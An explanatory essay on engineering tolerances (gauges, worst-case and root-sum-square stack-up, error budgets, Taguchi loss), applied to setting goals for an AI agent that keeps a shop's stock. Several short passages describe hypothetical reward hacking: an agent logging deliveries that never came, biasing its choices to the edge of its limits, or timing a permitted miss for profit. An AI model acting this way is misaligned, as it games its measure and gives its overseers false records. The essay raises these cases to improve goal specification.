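# Giving AI agents acceptable ranges of outcome: what engineering tolerances teach

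## What is a tolerance, and what would it mean to give one to an AI agent?

An engineering tolerance is the amount by which a result may differ from its intended value and still be good enough. The result can be the diameter of a shaft, the resistance of an electronic component or the time a fuse takes to blow. Designers state tolerances because no process gives exactly the same result twice. Tools wear, materials vary, rooms warm up, and measuring instruments have errors.

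An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and acts towards a goal, such as ordering goods for a shop. Its results vary because it works from imperfect forecasts and depends on suppliers and software outside its control. In the standard theory, an agent is given a quantity to maximize. Giving it a tolerance would instead mean setting a target and limits, as a designer does for a machined part, and accepting any result within those limits.

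### Target, limits, band and tolerance

The target, or nominal value, is the value a result should ideally have. The limits are the lowest and highest values the designer accepts, and the band, or range, includes the limits and everything between them. The tolerance is how far a result may deviate from the target in either direction, so with a target ν and a tolerance T, the band runs from ν − T to ν + T. For example, a length of 80 ± 0.6 mm has a target of 80 mm, a tolerance of 0.6 mm, and limits of 79.4 and 80.6 mm.

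Engineers do not all use "tolerance" in the same way. Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review from the aircraft maker Boeing, used the one-sided sense for symmetric bands and advised readers to always check which sense an author means. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2010), the international standard for the sizes of holes and shafts, defines tolerance as the whole distance between the limits, or 1.2 mm in the same example. The one-sided sense applies below.

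A tolerance band does not have to be centered on the nominal value, or even include it. The ISO system uses a letter for the band's position and a number for its width. A hole marked "90 F7" must measure between 90.036 and 90.071 mm, so a hole of exactly 90 mm fails. The nominal size here is only the reference point for the deviations.

This odd-looking band is chosen to suit the part that goes into the hole. A shaft marked "100 g6" must measure between 99.966 and 99.988 mm, and a hole marked "100 H7" must measure between 100.000 and 100.035 mm. The gap between them is therefore always between 0.012 and 0.069 mm, so every shaft turns freely in every hole and none rattles badly. The designer starts from the gaps the machine will work with and calculates the limits from them. The width of the band also depends on the size of the part. The 7 in "H7" allows a 20 mm hole a band of 0.021 mm and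 a 90 mm hole a band of 0.035 mm, and ISO counts the two as equally accurate.

### How limits came into manufacture

In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, Shewhart (1939), an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, traced the idea of interchangeable parts to about 1787, when manufacturers aimed for exact dimensions and set no limits on variation. They soon found that they could not make parts exactly alike, that they did not need to, and that trying cost too much. Shewhart dated the first one-sided limit to about 1840 and the first pair of limits to about 1870, with question marks beside the dates because authorities disagreed about them.

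Inspectors checked the one-sided limit with a "go" gauge, a piece of metal that had to fit the part. They pushed a plug gauge into the bearing and slipped a ring gauge over the shaft, and the difference between the two gauges guaranteed a minimum gap but not a maximum. A workshop could pass every inspection by making its shafts thin and its holes wide, but the assembled machine would then have too much play. To avoid that, workers kept each part as close to its gauge as they could, which brought back some of the old difficulty of trying to be exact. Adding a second gauge, the "no-go", which must not fit, meant that workers only had to stay between the two limits. Shewhart considered this a big step forward because it gave the producer more freedom and lowered the cost.

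Shop-floor practice was rougher than this sequence suggests. Alexander's *Tool of the Month* describes a boxed set of rifle gauges from about 1849 that belonged to Robbins & Lawrence, a Vermont company known for precision. Arms makers of the period commonly picked one finished gun as the pattern and required every part to fit it. The box has 83 holes and 89 slots, all unlabelled, and nobody now knows what tolerances they represented. One of the company's founders recalled allowing for a loss of about 38% on government rifles because of bad material and workmanship. When the California gold rush raised demand for guns, the company also sold its second-quality work, at the full government price.

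Even with two limits, some fraction of the parts always falls outside them. Finding and removing the causes costs money, and so does scrapping the parts, so Shewhart proposed reducing the fraction until further control costs as much as it saves. Some tests also destroy the part, such as testing when a fuse will blow, so the inspector has to judge the whole output from a sample. These two problems led engineers in 1924 to the control chart, a running plot that shows whether a process is still behaving as it did before. The chart needs measurements. Scholz points out that a pass/fail gauge is cheap enough to use on every part, but its results reveal much less about future production than a sample of measured values.

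### What a drawing specifies today

A modern engineering drawing gives separate limits for size and geometry, because a bent rod can have the correct diameter at every point along its length and still not slide into a straight hole. ISO warns that limits on diameter are in many cases not enough to secure the intended fit. A companion ISO standard, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), therefore supplies symbols for tolerances of form, orientation, location and run-out, which is the wobble of a surface as the part turns. The usual reference in the United States is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Dimensioning and Tolerancing* (2018, reaffirmed in 2024), known to engineers as Y14.5, which sets the symbols, rules and defaults for stating and reading such requirements.

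All of these limits apply to one part at a time. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2016) adds rules for requirements that a population of parts meets or fails as a whole. The inspector takes one measured value from each part, calculates a statistic such as the mean or the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and checks that statistic against the drawing.

### Four kinds of goal

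Engineers call the statement of what they want from a factory a "specification", and machine learning researchers have borrowed the word. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as conveying to a machine learning system precisely what its designers want. This is easy for some tasks, but for many others the designers cannot express what they mean mathematically.

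Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to keep 500 units of an item in stock, plus or minus 100. The target is 500, the limits are 400 and 600, and the tolerance is 100. The shop loses sales if it has too little stock, while excess stock ties up money and shelf space and may spoil. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as how many units to order given the current stock and a forecast. A reward is a number that the designers assign to the agent's actions or their results, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. X is the result that matters, here the number of units in stock. The shop could give the agent any of four kinds of goal.

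- Maximise a quantity: choose π so that E[X | π] is as large as possible, where E[X | π] is the average result to expect under that policy.
- Reach at least a threshold: X ≥ L. An agent that looks for a result that is good enough in this way, and does not look for the best one, is satisficing.
- Stay between two limits: L₁ ≤ X ≤ L₂.
- Produce a population of results with a stated mean and spread: mean(X₁, …, Xₙ) = m and sd(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ s, where sd is the standard deviation of n results.

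An agent told to maximise the shop's stock would fill the building. A minimum of 400 units, like a "go" gauge used alone, sets a limit on only one side, so an agent could meet it with 5,000. Limits of 400 and 600 rule out both too little and too much, as the "go" and "no-go" gauges do together.

Stock can meet the population requirement but not the band, or the band but not the population requirement. If it alternates between 350 and 650, its mean is exactly 500, but every count is outside the band. If it stays at 590 every week, it is always within the band, but its mean is 90 units too high. A shop needs the band if it cares about each bad week, while the mean is more useful if it cares about its average storage bill. It can also set both requirements.

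In practice, the agent must act before it knows X, because the sales and deliveries haven't happened yet. So no policy can guarantee a result within the limits. A usable instruction must either specify how often the result has to fall within them or set a condition only on the average result, and the agent may need to place different orders with the supplier depending on which is used.

### Why maximising an imperfect measure goes wrong

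Maximising causes trouble when the quantity is only a stand-in for what somebody wants. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the explanation is statistical. Let the measure be the true value plus an error, U = V + ε. An agent that compares many actions and takes the one with the highest U will tend to pick one with a large ε, and the more actions it compares, the larger that error tends to be. An agent can also act on the measure itself. Researchers speak of reward hacking when an AI system scores well on the measure used in training but fails at what the measure stood for. If the shop rewards its agent for the number of units in the stock records, the agent can raise its score by logging deliveries that never came. CSET compares such cases with the stories of King Midas and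 the genie in the lamp, in which someone gets exactly what they wished for but perhaps not what they wanted. It also compares them with principal–agent problems in economics, in which the person who takes on a task has a different understanding or different incentives from the person who gave it.

An upper limit of 600 removes an agent's reason to accumulate more than 600 items of stock, or to report more than 600 when they don't exist. It doesn't prevent false records, since the agent can still log a false count of 500.

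### What moves the stock

Work on tolerances deals mostly with parts and assemblies, while work on the goals of AI agents deals mostly with rewards and policies, and the two have developed largely separately. Applying a method from one to the other is therefore partly inference. Each step needs checking because an agent, unlike a shaft, makes choices, such as which orders to place. The example of the shop's stock is simple enough for these checks.

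An instruction to keep 500 ± 100 units must specify when it applies, much as a length on a drawing applies at a reference temperature, normally 20 °C. Suppose the shop counts its stock once a week, just after shelving the new delivery. The last count was 500. The agent expects sales of 40 units a day for seven days, so it plans to order 280 to bring the stock back to 500. The sales forecast, the order size, the delivery date and the count itself can each move the next count away from 500.

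| What goes wrong | Next count if nothing else goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Forecast: customers buy 44 units a day, not 40 | 472 |
| Order size: the supplier ships only full cases of 24, so 288 units come | 508 |
| Delivery date: the goods come two days late, after two more days of sales | 420 |
| Stock count: the staff overlook 10 units in a back room | 490 |

Each of these counts is within the limits. If all four things happen in the same week, the shop sells 44 units a day for nine days and receives 288, which leaves 500 + 288 − 396 = 392 units. The staff overlook ten of them and record 382. Both the real and the recorded stock are now below the lower limit, though no single error was large enough to take either below it.

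## How do the tolerances of several parts add up, and how is a total shared out among them?

In the shop's bad week, four tolerable errors added up to a failure. Machine designers face the same problem whenever parts fit together, and they call the combined deviation the stack-up. They either calculate how far the whole can deviate from the tolerances of its parts, or start with the deviation the whole can tolerate and divide it among the parts.

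### A formula for the whole

Scholz begins with a function that turns the dimensions of the parts, X₁ to Xₙ, into the one result that matters for the assembly, A. For small deviations a smooth function is close to linear, so

A ≈ ν_A + a₁(X₁ − ν₁) + … + aₙ(Xₙ − νₙ)

Here νᵢ is the target of part i, and ν_A is the result when every part is exactly on target. The coefficient aᵢ is how much A changes when part i grows by one unit. When blocks lie end to end, every coefficient is 1. For the gap between a hole and a shaft, the hole's coefficient is 1 and the shaft's is −1, because a thicker shaft leaves a smaller gap.

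The shop's next count is the last count plus the delivery, minus daily sales times the number of days, minus any units the staff overlook. The plan was 40 sales a day for seven days, so one extra sale a day lowers the count by 7, and one extra day lowers it by 40. With the errors of the bad week, the linear formula gives 500 − 28 − 80 + 8 − 10 = 390, but the staff recorded 382. The formula is 8 units too high because a linear formula leaves out products of two deviations, in this case four extra sales a day times two extra days.

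That gap is small enough to ignore here, but for some functions the linear formula fails completely. Scholz's example is the distance of a drilled hole from its intended position, √(X₁² + X₂²), where X₁ and X₂ are the errors sideways and lengthways. The graph of this function is a cone with its tip at the target, so no flat surface approximates it there. Scholz had met such cases in practice and found that the literature rarely acknowledged them.

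### Worst-case stacking

The cautious way to combine tolerances is to suppose that every part sits at whichever of its limits does the most harm. The term aᵢ(Xᵢ − νᵢ) can then be as large as |aᵢ|Tᵢ, where Tᵢ is the tolerance of part i. The tolerance of the whole is the sum:

T_A = |a₁|T₁ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

If this sum is within what the assembly can tolerate and every part is within its own limits, every assembly is mathematically certain to fit. This guarantee holds however the parts vary between their limits, but it requires checking every part.

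The drawback of worst-case stacking is its cost. Shraim and Littell's *Tolerance Stack-up Analysis in Manufacturing-Based Capstone Projects*, a paper on teaching the subject to engineering students, gives the example of a ten-inch assembly made of five parts, each with a tolerance of 0.015 inches. Worst-case stacking gives the assembly a tolerance of 0.075 inches. A designer who needs 0.050 would have to hold each part to 0.010, which costs more and may be unnecessary. The problem grows with the number of parts, since each of n equal parts receives only one nth of the total.

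### Root-sum-square stacking

Most assemblies come nowhere near the worst case, because some parts are a little too large while others are a little too small. Root-sum-square (RSS) stacking puts a number on this cancellation. It needs four assumptions:

- The parts vary at random, in a stable way.
- Their deviations are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another.
- The average of each part is exactly on target.
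- Each part follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a tolerance equal to three standard deviations. About 99.73% of parts are then inside their limits.

To see where the formula comes from, take two deviations, d₁ and d₂. The square of their sum is d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. If the deviations are independent and average zero, the product d₁d₂ is positive as much as it is negative, and its average is zero as well. Only the squares remain. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, of the whole is therefore the sum of the variances of the contributions. Multiplying each standard deviation by three turns this into a rule for tolerances:

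T_A = √(a₁²T₁² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

Scholz compares worst-case stacking to crossing a box along its edges, from one corner to the opposite one, and RSS to taking the diagonal. For the five parts in Shraim and Littell's example, RSS gives a total of 0.034 inches, within the 0.050 the designer wanted. To use RSS, the designer has to accept that about 0.27% of assemblies may fall outside the calculated tolerance and that a few parts will be outside their own limits. The factory also has to measure samples of parts to show that its processes are stable.

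Suppose the shop can hold each of its four sources of error to a contribution of ±40 units. That means a delivery no more than a day early or late, sales within about 5.7 units a day of the forecast, and an order and a count that are each right to within 40 units. Worst-case stacking gives 4 × 40 = 160, which exceeds the limit of 100, but RSS gives √(4 × 40²) = 80, which is within it. Under the RSS assumptions, the stock would leave its band about once in 5,700 weeks, or roughly once a century.

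### Independence, and worst cases on purpose

That century depends mostly on the assumption that the parts' errors are independent. Scholz calls independence probably the most essential cornerstone of the statistical method, since random errors don't cancel if they all go in the same direction. This can happen when several parts in an assembly come from the same machine, or when heat expands them all together. In the shop, a holiday might raise sales and delay the delivery in the same week, and both would lower the stock. Several AI agents built on the same model might also err together.

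When deviations are related, the product term 2d₁d₂ no longer averages zero and has to go back into the formula. Let tᵢ = |aᵢ|Tᵢ be the contribution of part i, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between contributions i and j. Correlation is 0 when two contributions have no linear relation and 1 when they move in perfect step. Then

T_A² = Σ tᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼtᵢtⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair. For the shop, with the same correlation ρ between all six pairs, this comes to T_A = 40√(4 + 12ρ). A correlation of 0.5 gives about 126, and the stock leaves its band about once in 57 weeks, a hundred times as often as before. The plan passes only while ρ is below about 0.19. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 160, the worst case.

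According to Scholz, the worst case should be extremely rare and usually happens only when somebody deliberately chooses the worst possible parts for one assembly. Under the RSS assumptions, the chance that all four of the shop's contributions reach their upper limits in the same week is about three in a trillion.

Unlike a lathe, which doesn't choose its errors, an agent makes some of the choices that move the stock. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for never running out. The agent could take the highest forecast it can defend, round its orders up, and ask for early delivery. If it also lets a favorable counting error stand, the stock can reach 660 with every contribution within tolerance. Worst-case stacking is therefore the safer rule for whatever the agent decides, while RSS suits the behavior of customers and carriers. If the agent controls two of the contributions and the other two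 are random, the stack is 80 + √(40² + 40²), or about 137, and the plan fails.

### Why assemblies failed more often than predicted

Factories that adopted RSS found that more of their assemblies failed than the formula predicted, partly because measurements of real parts often didn't fit the bell curve it assumes. A distribution that puts more parts near the limits has a larger standard deviation for the same tolerance. The usual correction is to multiply the RSS result by an inflation factor c, equal to three standard deviations divided by the tolerance T. For instance, if every value in the band is equally likely, the standard deviation is T/√3 and c is √3, or 1.732. The table applies some of the factors that Scholz lists to the shop's stock.

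| Distribution of each contribution over its band | Factor c | Stack-up for the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1 | 80 |
| Triangular | 1.225 | 98 |
| Half a cosine wave | 1.306 | 104 |
| Elliptical | 1.5 | 120 |
| Uniform (all values equally likely) | 1.732 | 139 |
| U-shaped, with most values near the limits | 2.023 | 162 |

The last figure can't be right, because four contributions that stay within ±40 can never add up to more than 160. The method treats the sum of the contributions as nearly normal, which works well for many parts but poorly for a few with such an extreme distribution. Scholz warns against trusting the approximation far from the center, even where it is good overall. When the calculated success rate is 99.73%, the actual rate may be 98%, which means about seven times as many failures.

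Some inflation factors came from experience rather than from a distribution. In 1962 Bender proposed 1.5, arguing that machine operators usually name about two-thirds of the true spread when asked what tolerance they can hold. Gilson's factor of 1.6 came from an empirical formula introduced with the words "Without going deeply into a mathematical analysis". Scholz is clearly unimpressed. Either factor would turn the shop's pass into a failure.

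### Errors that do not average out

A second cause of failures was that the average part was often off target. Tools wear, and nobody can center a process perfectly. Some machinists also leave extra metal on purpose, because they can cut more off later but must scrap a part if they cut too much. If one workshop makes its bolts slightly thick for this reason and another makes its holes slightly narrow, the bolts may not fit.

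Engineers call such a persistent error a mean shift. If the shop's supplier always rounds an order up to the next full case of 24, each week's delivery will be about 12 units too large on average. An inflation factor gives some protection, but it treats the shift as extra randomness, which would partly cancel, while a real shift never cancels from one assembly to the next. Greenwood and Chase called using an inflation factor this way a Band-Aid. Scholz partly defends it, arguing that people who notice a shift re-center the machine and usually land slightly off target elsewhere, so over time the shifts do become random variation. But re-centering may not be wise, since a steady shift normally produces rejects on one side only and repeated re-centering produces them on both.

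Mansoor proposed a more direct treatment in 1963, which Greenwood and Chase later developed. Suppose the average of each part may be off by a fraction s of its tolerance. If the part still has to stay inside its limits, its random variation must shrink to the remaining fraction, 1 − s. The shifts might all be harmful, so the formula adds them as in the worst case and combines the random variation by RSS:

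T_A = s(|a₁|T₁ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ) + (1 − s)√(a₁²T₁² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

With s = 0 this is RSS, and with s = 1 it is worst-case stacking. With s = 0.5 it is the average of the two, a rule Spotts suggested in 1978. For the shop, the total is 160s + 80(1 − s) = 80 + 80s, which is within the limit only if s is at most 0.25. So each of the four contributions can have a habitual error of 10 units, provided that its random part shrinks from 40 to 30.

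Small habitual errors matter more as the chain gets longer. With 100 equal parts of tolerance T, RSS gives 10T. If each part's average may be off by a fifth of its tolerance, the total rises to 28T, of which 20T comes from the shifts. The Six Sigma quality program allows for the same problem by assuming that a process average will drift by 1.5 standard deviations in the long run, as Shraim and Littell explain. With that drift, a process whose limits are three standard deviations from the target rejects 6.7% of its output, about 25 times the 0.27% of a centered one. With limits at six standard deviations, it rejects 3.4 per million.

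Adding up all the shifts as if each made the total error worse may overstate their effect. If different people set up different machines, some averages will be high and others low. Scholz therefore stacked the shifts statistically as well. But while part-to-part variation is new in every assembly, the shifts stay the same once the machines are set up, so an unlucky combination could spoil most of the output until somebody corrects the machines. To guard against this, Scholz calculated one RSS bound for the shifts and another for the remaining variation, and added the two. If all shifts of up to a fifth of the tolerance are equally likely, the sum is 1.346 times the plain RSS result, or 108 for the shop.

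That figure is conservative, because it lets a part have its full random variation even when its average is far off target. Scholz got a closer estimate with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values and calculates the result. For chains of 2 to 20 parts, Scholz drew 10,000 sets of shifts for each length and calculated how far the upper end of the assembly's variation would lie from its target, as a multiple of the RSS tolerance. From about five parts on, the length of the chain hardly mattered. The multiples followed a bell curve with an average of about 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. Three standard deviations above the average is 1.25, which would put the shop almost exactly at its limit of 100. For 100 parts, the stack would be 12.5T instead of 28T.

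Simulation also doesn't need the linear formula. The shop could simulate thousands of weeks in which holidays both raise sales and delay deliveries, multiply sales by days directly, and count how often the stock leaves its band. But it would still have to know how often holidays have both effects.

### Sharing out a total at the lowest cost

Designers more often start with the total tolerance than with the tolerances of the parts, so they must decide how much of the total to give each part. Equal shares are simple but rarely cheapest, since some parts cost more to make precisely than others.

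Suppose that holding part i to a contribution of Tᵢ costs cᵢ/Tᵢ, so halving a tolerance doubles its cost. Loosening the tolerance slightly then saves cᵢ/Tᵢ² per unit of loosening. Under worst-case stacking, each unit of loosening uses up one unit of the total, whichever part receives it. If one part saved more per unit than another, the designer could save money by moving some tolerance to it. The cheapest division therefore makes cᵢ/Tᵢ² the same for every part, so Tᵢ is proportional to the square root of cᵢ.

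Under RSS the parts share a budget for the sum of their squared tolerances. Loosening a part by one unit uses about 2Tᵢ of that budget, so loosening an already loose part uses more. The ratio cᵢ/Tᵢ³ must now be equal for all parts, which makes Tᵢ proportional to the cube root of cᵢ.

Suppose the shop has a total tolerance of 100 to divide among four sources of error, and the delivery date costs eight times as much to control as each of the other three.

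| Rule and division | Each of the three cheap ones | Delivery date | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS, equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0.220 |
| RSS, cheapest | 37.8 | 75.6 | 0.185 |
| Worst case, equal shares | 25 | 25 | 0.440 |
| Worst case, cheapest | 17.2 | 48.5 | 0.340 |

Under RSS, the cheapest division costs about 16% less than equal shares. Choosing RSS over the worst case saves about 45% when each uses its cheapest division, but this larger saving depends on the errors being independent. If their correlation is really 0.5, the cheapest RSS division has a true stack-up of 151 and the shop's plan fails.

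The delivery date has twice the tolerance of each other source, and because RSS adds squares, it accounts for four-sevenths of the total variance. This calculation is easy to get wrong: when Shraim and Littell asked five student teams to calculate each part's contribution to an assembly's variation, one team divided standard deviations instead of variances. Shraim and Littell also note that the largest contributor is not necessarily the one to improve, since cost matters too, and refer readers to methods that Chase and colleagues published in 1990.

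Real costs may rise faster than c/T. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping large services running, warns that one more step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. If a contribution's cost grows as c/T², so that a tolerance ten times tighter costs 100 times as much, the RSS rule uses the fourth root of c, and the shares that minimize total cost are closer together. The delivery date would then get about 1.7 times the tolerance of the others instead of twice.

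### Margins that belong to nobody yet

These calculations assume that the designer has listed every source of error. Spacecraft engineers don't expect to, so they hold back part of the total. Under NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), engineers first estimate the mass of each item from its current design. They then add to each an allowance for the growth they expect at that stage of the design, which gives the predicted mass. The margin is the mass limit, set by what the rocket can lift or what the project has been allotted, minus the predicted mass of the whole spacecraft. It is expressed as a percentage of the current estimate. A spacecraft with a current estimate of 780 kg, expected growth of 90 kg and a limit of 1,000 kg has a margin of 130 kg, or 16.7%.

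The required margin shrinks as the engineers learn more. It must be above 15% up to the system requirements review, above 10% at the preliminary design review, above 5% at the critical design review and above 2% at the review before spacecraft assembly. After that it may fall to zero. For electrical power, the requirement starts at more than 25% and ends at more than 5%. A team that expects to exceed its allocation has to tell the project and start working on the problem, so that its overrun doesn't spread to other teams.

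This extra margin is for what NASA calls "unknown unknowns", and the whole mission shares it. The stated reason for sharing it is to keep the reserve small, and RSS stacking shows how that can work. If each of four subsystems kept its own 40 kg reserve against surprises, the total would be 160 kg. If the surprises are independent, a shared reserve of 80 kg gives similar protection, because the subsystems are unlikely to all need their full 40 kg at once.

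The shop already has such a reserve. Its four contributions of 40 combine to 80 under RSS, and its limit is 100. A fifth, unforeseen source of error could contribute up to ±60 if it is random and independent of the others, because √(80² + 60²) = 100. If the new error is always in the same direction, as a mean shift is, the reserve is only 20 units.

### An error budget

NASA's engineers hope they won't need their margin, but Google's engineers treat a certain amount of failure as a budget they can use. They set a quarterly target, called a service level objective, for the fraction of requests a service answers successfully. If the target is 99.999%, the remaining 0.001% is the error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of that budget.

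The budget is meant to settle a standing conflict between product developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes because each one can break something. A monitoring system that belongs to neither side measures the failures, and releases go ahead as long as some budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop while the teams make the service more robust. Google says that developers who see the budget running low start asking for more testing themselves. This depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop a release. Network faults and power failures also count against the budget, even if no developer caused them.

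A tolerance allocation gives each part its share in advance. An error budget is a shared total that faults use up in the order they occur. That is more flexible, but the budget counts failures regardless of how serious they are. In Google's example, an address book might fail to show some profile pictures, or it might show one user's private contacts to another, and the number of bad requests could be the same. In the second case Google would shut the service down, even though many more requests would then fail. A shop that lets its agent miss the band once a quarter has the same problem, since a count of 399 and an empty shelf each count as one miss. The agent could also plan the miss for a week when missing is profitable.

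Google treats the availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. Extra reliability costs money and slows development, and users on an unreliable phone connection won't notice it. It can also lead other teams to rely on a service too much. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on many machines coordinate. The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages were visible to users.

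In response, Google's engineers deliberately switch Chubby off for a while in any quarter when no real failure has used up the allowance. Teams that depend on it too heavily soon find out, in an outage that the engineers control. The agreed level of service hadn't changed, but the other teams had relied on the better service they actually got. Others can therefore use a tolerance safely only if they design for the whole band. If the shop's stock stays near 500 for a year, a manager may start promising customers 480 units at a day's notice, even though the band allows the stock to fall to 400.

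Google also sets stricter targets internally than it advertises. The difference is another margin held in reserve, this time between a team and its customers, and it gives the team time to fix a problem before customers notice.

### Passing ranges between teams

All these methods need somebody to fix the target and the total before the parts get their shares. In a large design project, each team's best choice depends on choices that other teams haven't made yet. *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (Sobek, Ward and Liker, 1999) contrasts how Toyota dealt with this in the 1990s with the usual practice of American carmakers. At the American companies, a team would pick one design early and pass it on. Other teams criticized it, the first team changed it, and each change led to others. Hundreds of engineers told the researchers that this process often never settled and stopped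 when time ran out.

Toyota's teams told each other what they could accept. A team might promise a noise reduction of 15 to 30 decibels, or ask for at least a certain volume of space. Each team then looked for solutions where its range overlapped with the others', and all the teams narrowed their ranges as test results came in. They also promised to stay inside the ranges they had announced, so others could start work before the design was final.

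If the shop's daily sales may be anywhere from 34 to 46 units, any order from 222 to 338 units keeps next week's stock between 400 and 600, as long as nothing else goes wrong. The supplier ships only full cases of 24, and the van holds 300 units. Orders of 240, 264 and 288 units meet all three constraints. An agent that asked for exactly 280 would have had to start again, because 280 units don't make a whole number of cases.

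Toyota handled tolerances similarly. American body engineers sent the factory drawings with a target and limits for each part. The factory often made expensive changes to its stamping dies (the tools that press sheet metal into shape) so that each part met its limits. It put the parts together only after that, and often had to change the dies again. Toyota's body engineers sent targets without tolerances. The factory made parts as close to the targets as it could, riveted them into a trial body, and changed whichever dies were cheapest to change until the body looked right. It set the tolerances last, based on the precision its machines could achieve. A part could be a few millimeters off its drawing if the gaps between the panels were tight and even.

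There is little evidence that this way of working is better. Sobek and colleagues report that Toyota designed its car bodies several months faster than Chrysler, but Toyota also had unusually experienced engineers and powerful chief engineers, and the researchers say that no single secret explains its success. Liker (2021), in *Front-Load Your Design Process By Using Set-Based Design*, recalls that the team went to Japan expecting to find the method, but people at Mazda and Nissan, which it visited before Toyota, seemed not to recognize it. The 1999 article also mentions firms that did well by repeatedly revising a single design, among them Microsoft, and cites research suggesting that this works when revisions are quick and cheap. Software agents can often revise a plan in seconds, so they may gain less from exchanging ranges than carmakers do. They have more to gain when a step is hard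 to undo, for example once a supplier has shipped an order.

A range passed from one team to another also carries less information than a tolerance with a known distribution. If the sales team promises only a range of 34 to 46 units a day, the agent that places the orders doesn't know whether 46 is a rare extreme or a normal Saturday, or whether high sales come with late deliveries. It therefore can't use RSS and has to use worst-case stacking, which is expensive, and plan for every combination of values that the ranges allow.

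## Is every result inside the limits equally good?

Stacking and sharing tolerances only requires checking whether each result is within its limits. In the shop, a count of 401 units passes and a count of 399 fails, although two units of stock make almost no difference. A count of 500 also passes, but earns the agent no more credit than 401. Riemer (2002) calls this the goalpost view in *Managing quality through the quality loss function*, a summary of an article by the accounting researchers Albright and Roth. A football scores the same whether it flies through the middle of the posts or nearly hits one on its way through.

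The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi rejected the view that every result inside the limits is equally good, and put a cost on every deviation from the target. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues explain the idea in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* with a resistor specified as 5 ± 0.10 ohms. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 ohms fails, but swapping one for the other would not noticeably change how any circuit behaves. Other quality experts, such as W. Edwards Deming, had noticed this before, but as far as Maghsoodloo and colleagues know, Taguchi was the first to recommend quantifying it. He defined quality as the loss a product causes to society after it leaves the factory, which can include repairs, warranty claims, customers' wasted time and damage to the environment.

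### From a deviation to a cost

Let L(y) be the loss when the result is y, and let m be the target (the ν of the stacking formulas). Nobody knows the exact form of L, but Yusof (2017), in *Robust Engineering Using Taguchi Method*, gets an approximation from a Taylor series, which describes a smooth function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there:

L(y) = L(m) + L′(m)(y − m) + ½L″(m)(y − m)² + …

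The first term is zero because a result exactly on target causes no loss. The second is zero because the loss is lowest at the target, so the curve is level there. For small deviations the later terms, which contain higher powers of y − m, are small enough to drop. That leaves

L(y) ≈ k(y − m)²

where k is half the curvature at the target. Doubling a deviation therefore quadruples the loss.

Nobody can observe that curvature directly, so engineers usually calculate k from the cost at a limit. If a result at the limit costs A and the tolerance is T, then k = A/T². For a resistor with a tolerance of 0.10 ohm and a loss of $0.30 at the limit, k is 0.30/0.10², or $30 per square ohm. Maghsoodloo and colleagues say that companies generally know more about losses at a limit than anywhere else, because of customer complaints. *Taguchi Analysis*, an introduction to the method, suggests that engineers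 could instead use the deviation at which half the customers would complain or need warranty work.

Suppose the shop loses $1,000 in a week when its stock is at either limit. Then k = 1,000/100² = 0.1, in dollars per squared unit. A count of 490 costs $10, a count of 450 costs $250, and a count of 401 costs $980.

### Spread and offset

The average loss depends on how widely the results vary and on how far their average is from the target. Let μ be the average and σ the standard deviation. Each deviation from the target is the sum of two pieces, (y − μ) + (μ − m). As in root-sum-square (RSS) stacking, the product of the two pieces averages zero when the sum is squared, which leaves

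average loss = k[σ² + (μ − m)²]

*Design for Quality* (Pattipati, 2013) identifies the two terms as the variance and the squared bias, which statisticians also have to balance when they fit models to data.

The table applies the formula to three ways of keeping the shop's stock. The last column shows the loss the shop would calculate if it counted only the weeks outside the band, at $1,000 each.

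| Weekly stock | Loss from spread | Loss from offset | Average loss | Counting failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 400 to 600 | $333 | $0 | $333 | $0 |
| Bell curve around 500, three standard deviations to each limit | $111 | $0 | $111 | $2.70 |
| Always 410 | $0 | $810 | $810 | $0 |

The bell curve is the only pattern that fails a check, about once in seven years, but it is by far the cheapest. An agent that always stops at 410 never fails, but it costs the shop more than seven times as much. That agent could remove the whole loss by ordering 90 extra units once and then continuing as before.

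In factories, too, moving the average is often easier than reducing the spread. *Taguchi Analysis* describes a two-step procedure. Engineers first look for settings that make the product vary less when conditions such as humidity or the batch of material change. They then move the average to the target using another setting that doesn't affect the spread, if they can find one.

### The stories about Sony and Ford

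The usual evidence for Taguchi's view is a comparison of two Sony factories that made the same television tube. In *"Famous" Mythological(?) Studies* (Daniels, 1999), Beverly Daniels asked an online quality forum whether this and similar stories were myths. A consultant named Jay Warner traced the Sony story to a 1985 book by Wu and Moore, which cites the newspaper *Asahi* of April 17, 1979. Warner had never found the article or seen a translation.

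In Warner's account, the San Diego factory shipped no tubes outside the limits for color density, but its tubes varied across nearly the whole permitted range. Color density in the Tokyo factory's tubes followed a bell curve, and about three in a thousand were outside the limits. Customers preferred the Tokyo sets by a wide margin. Riemer adds that the Tokyo factory also had lower warranty costs.

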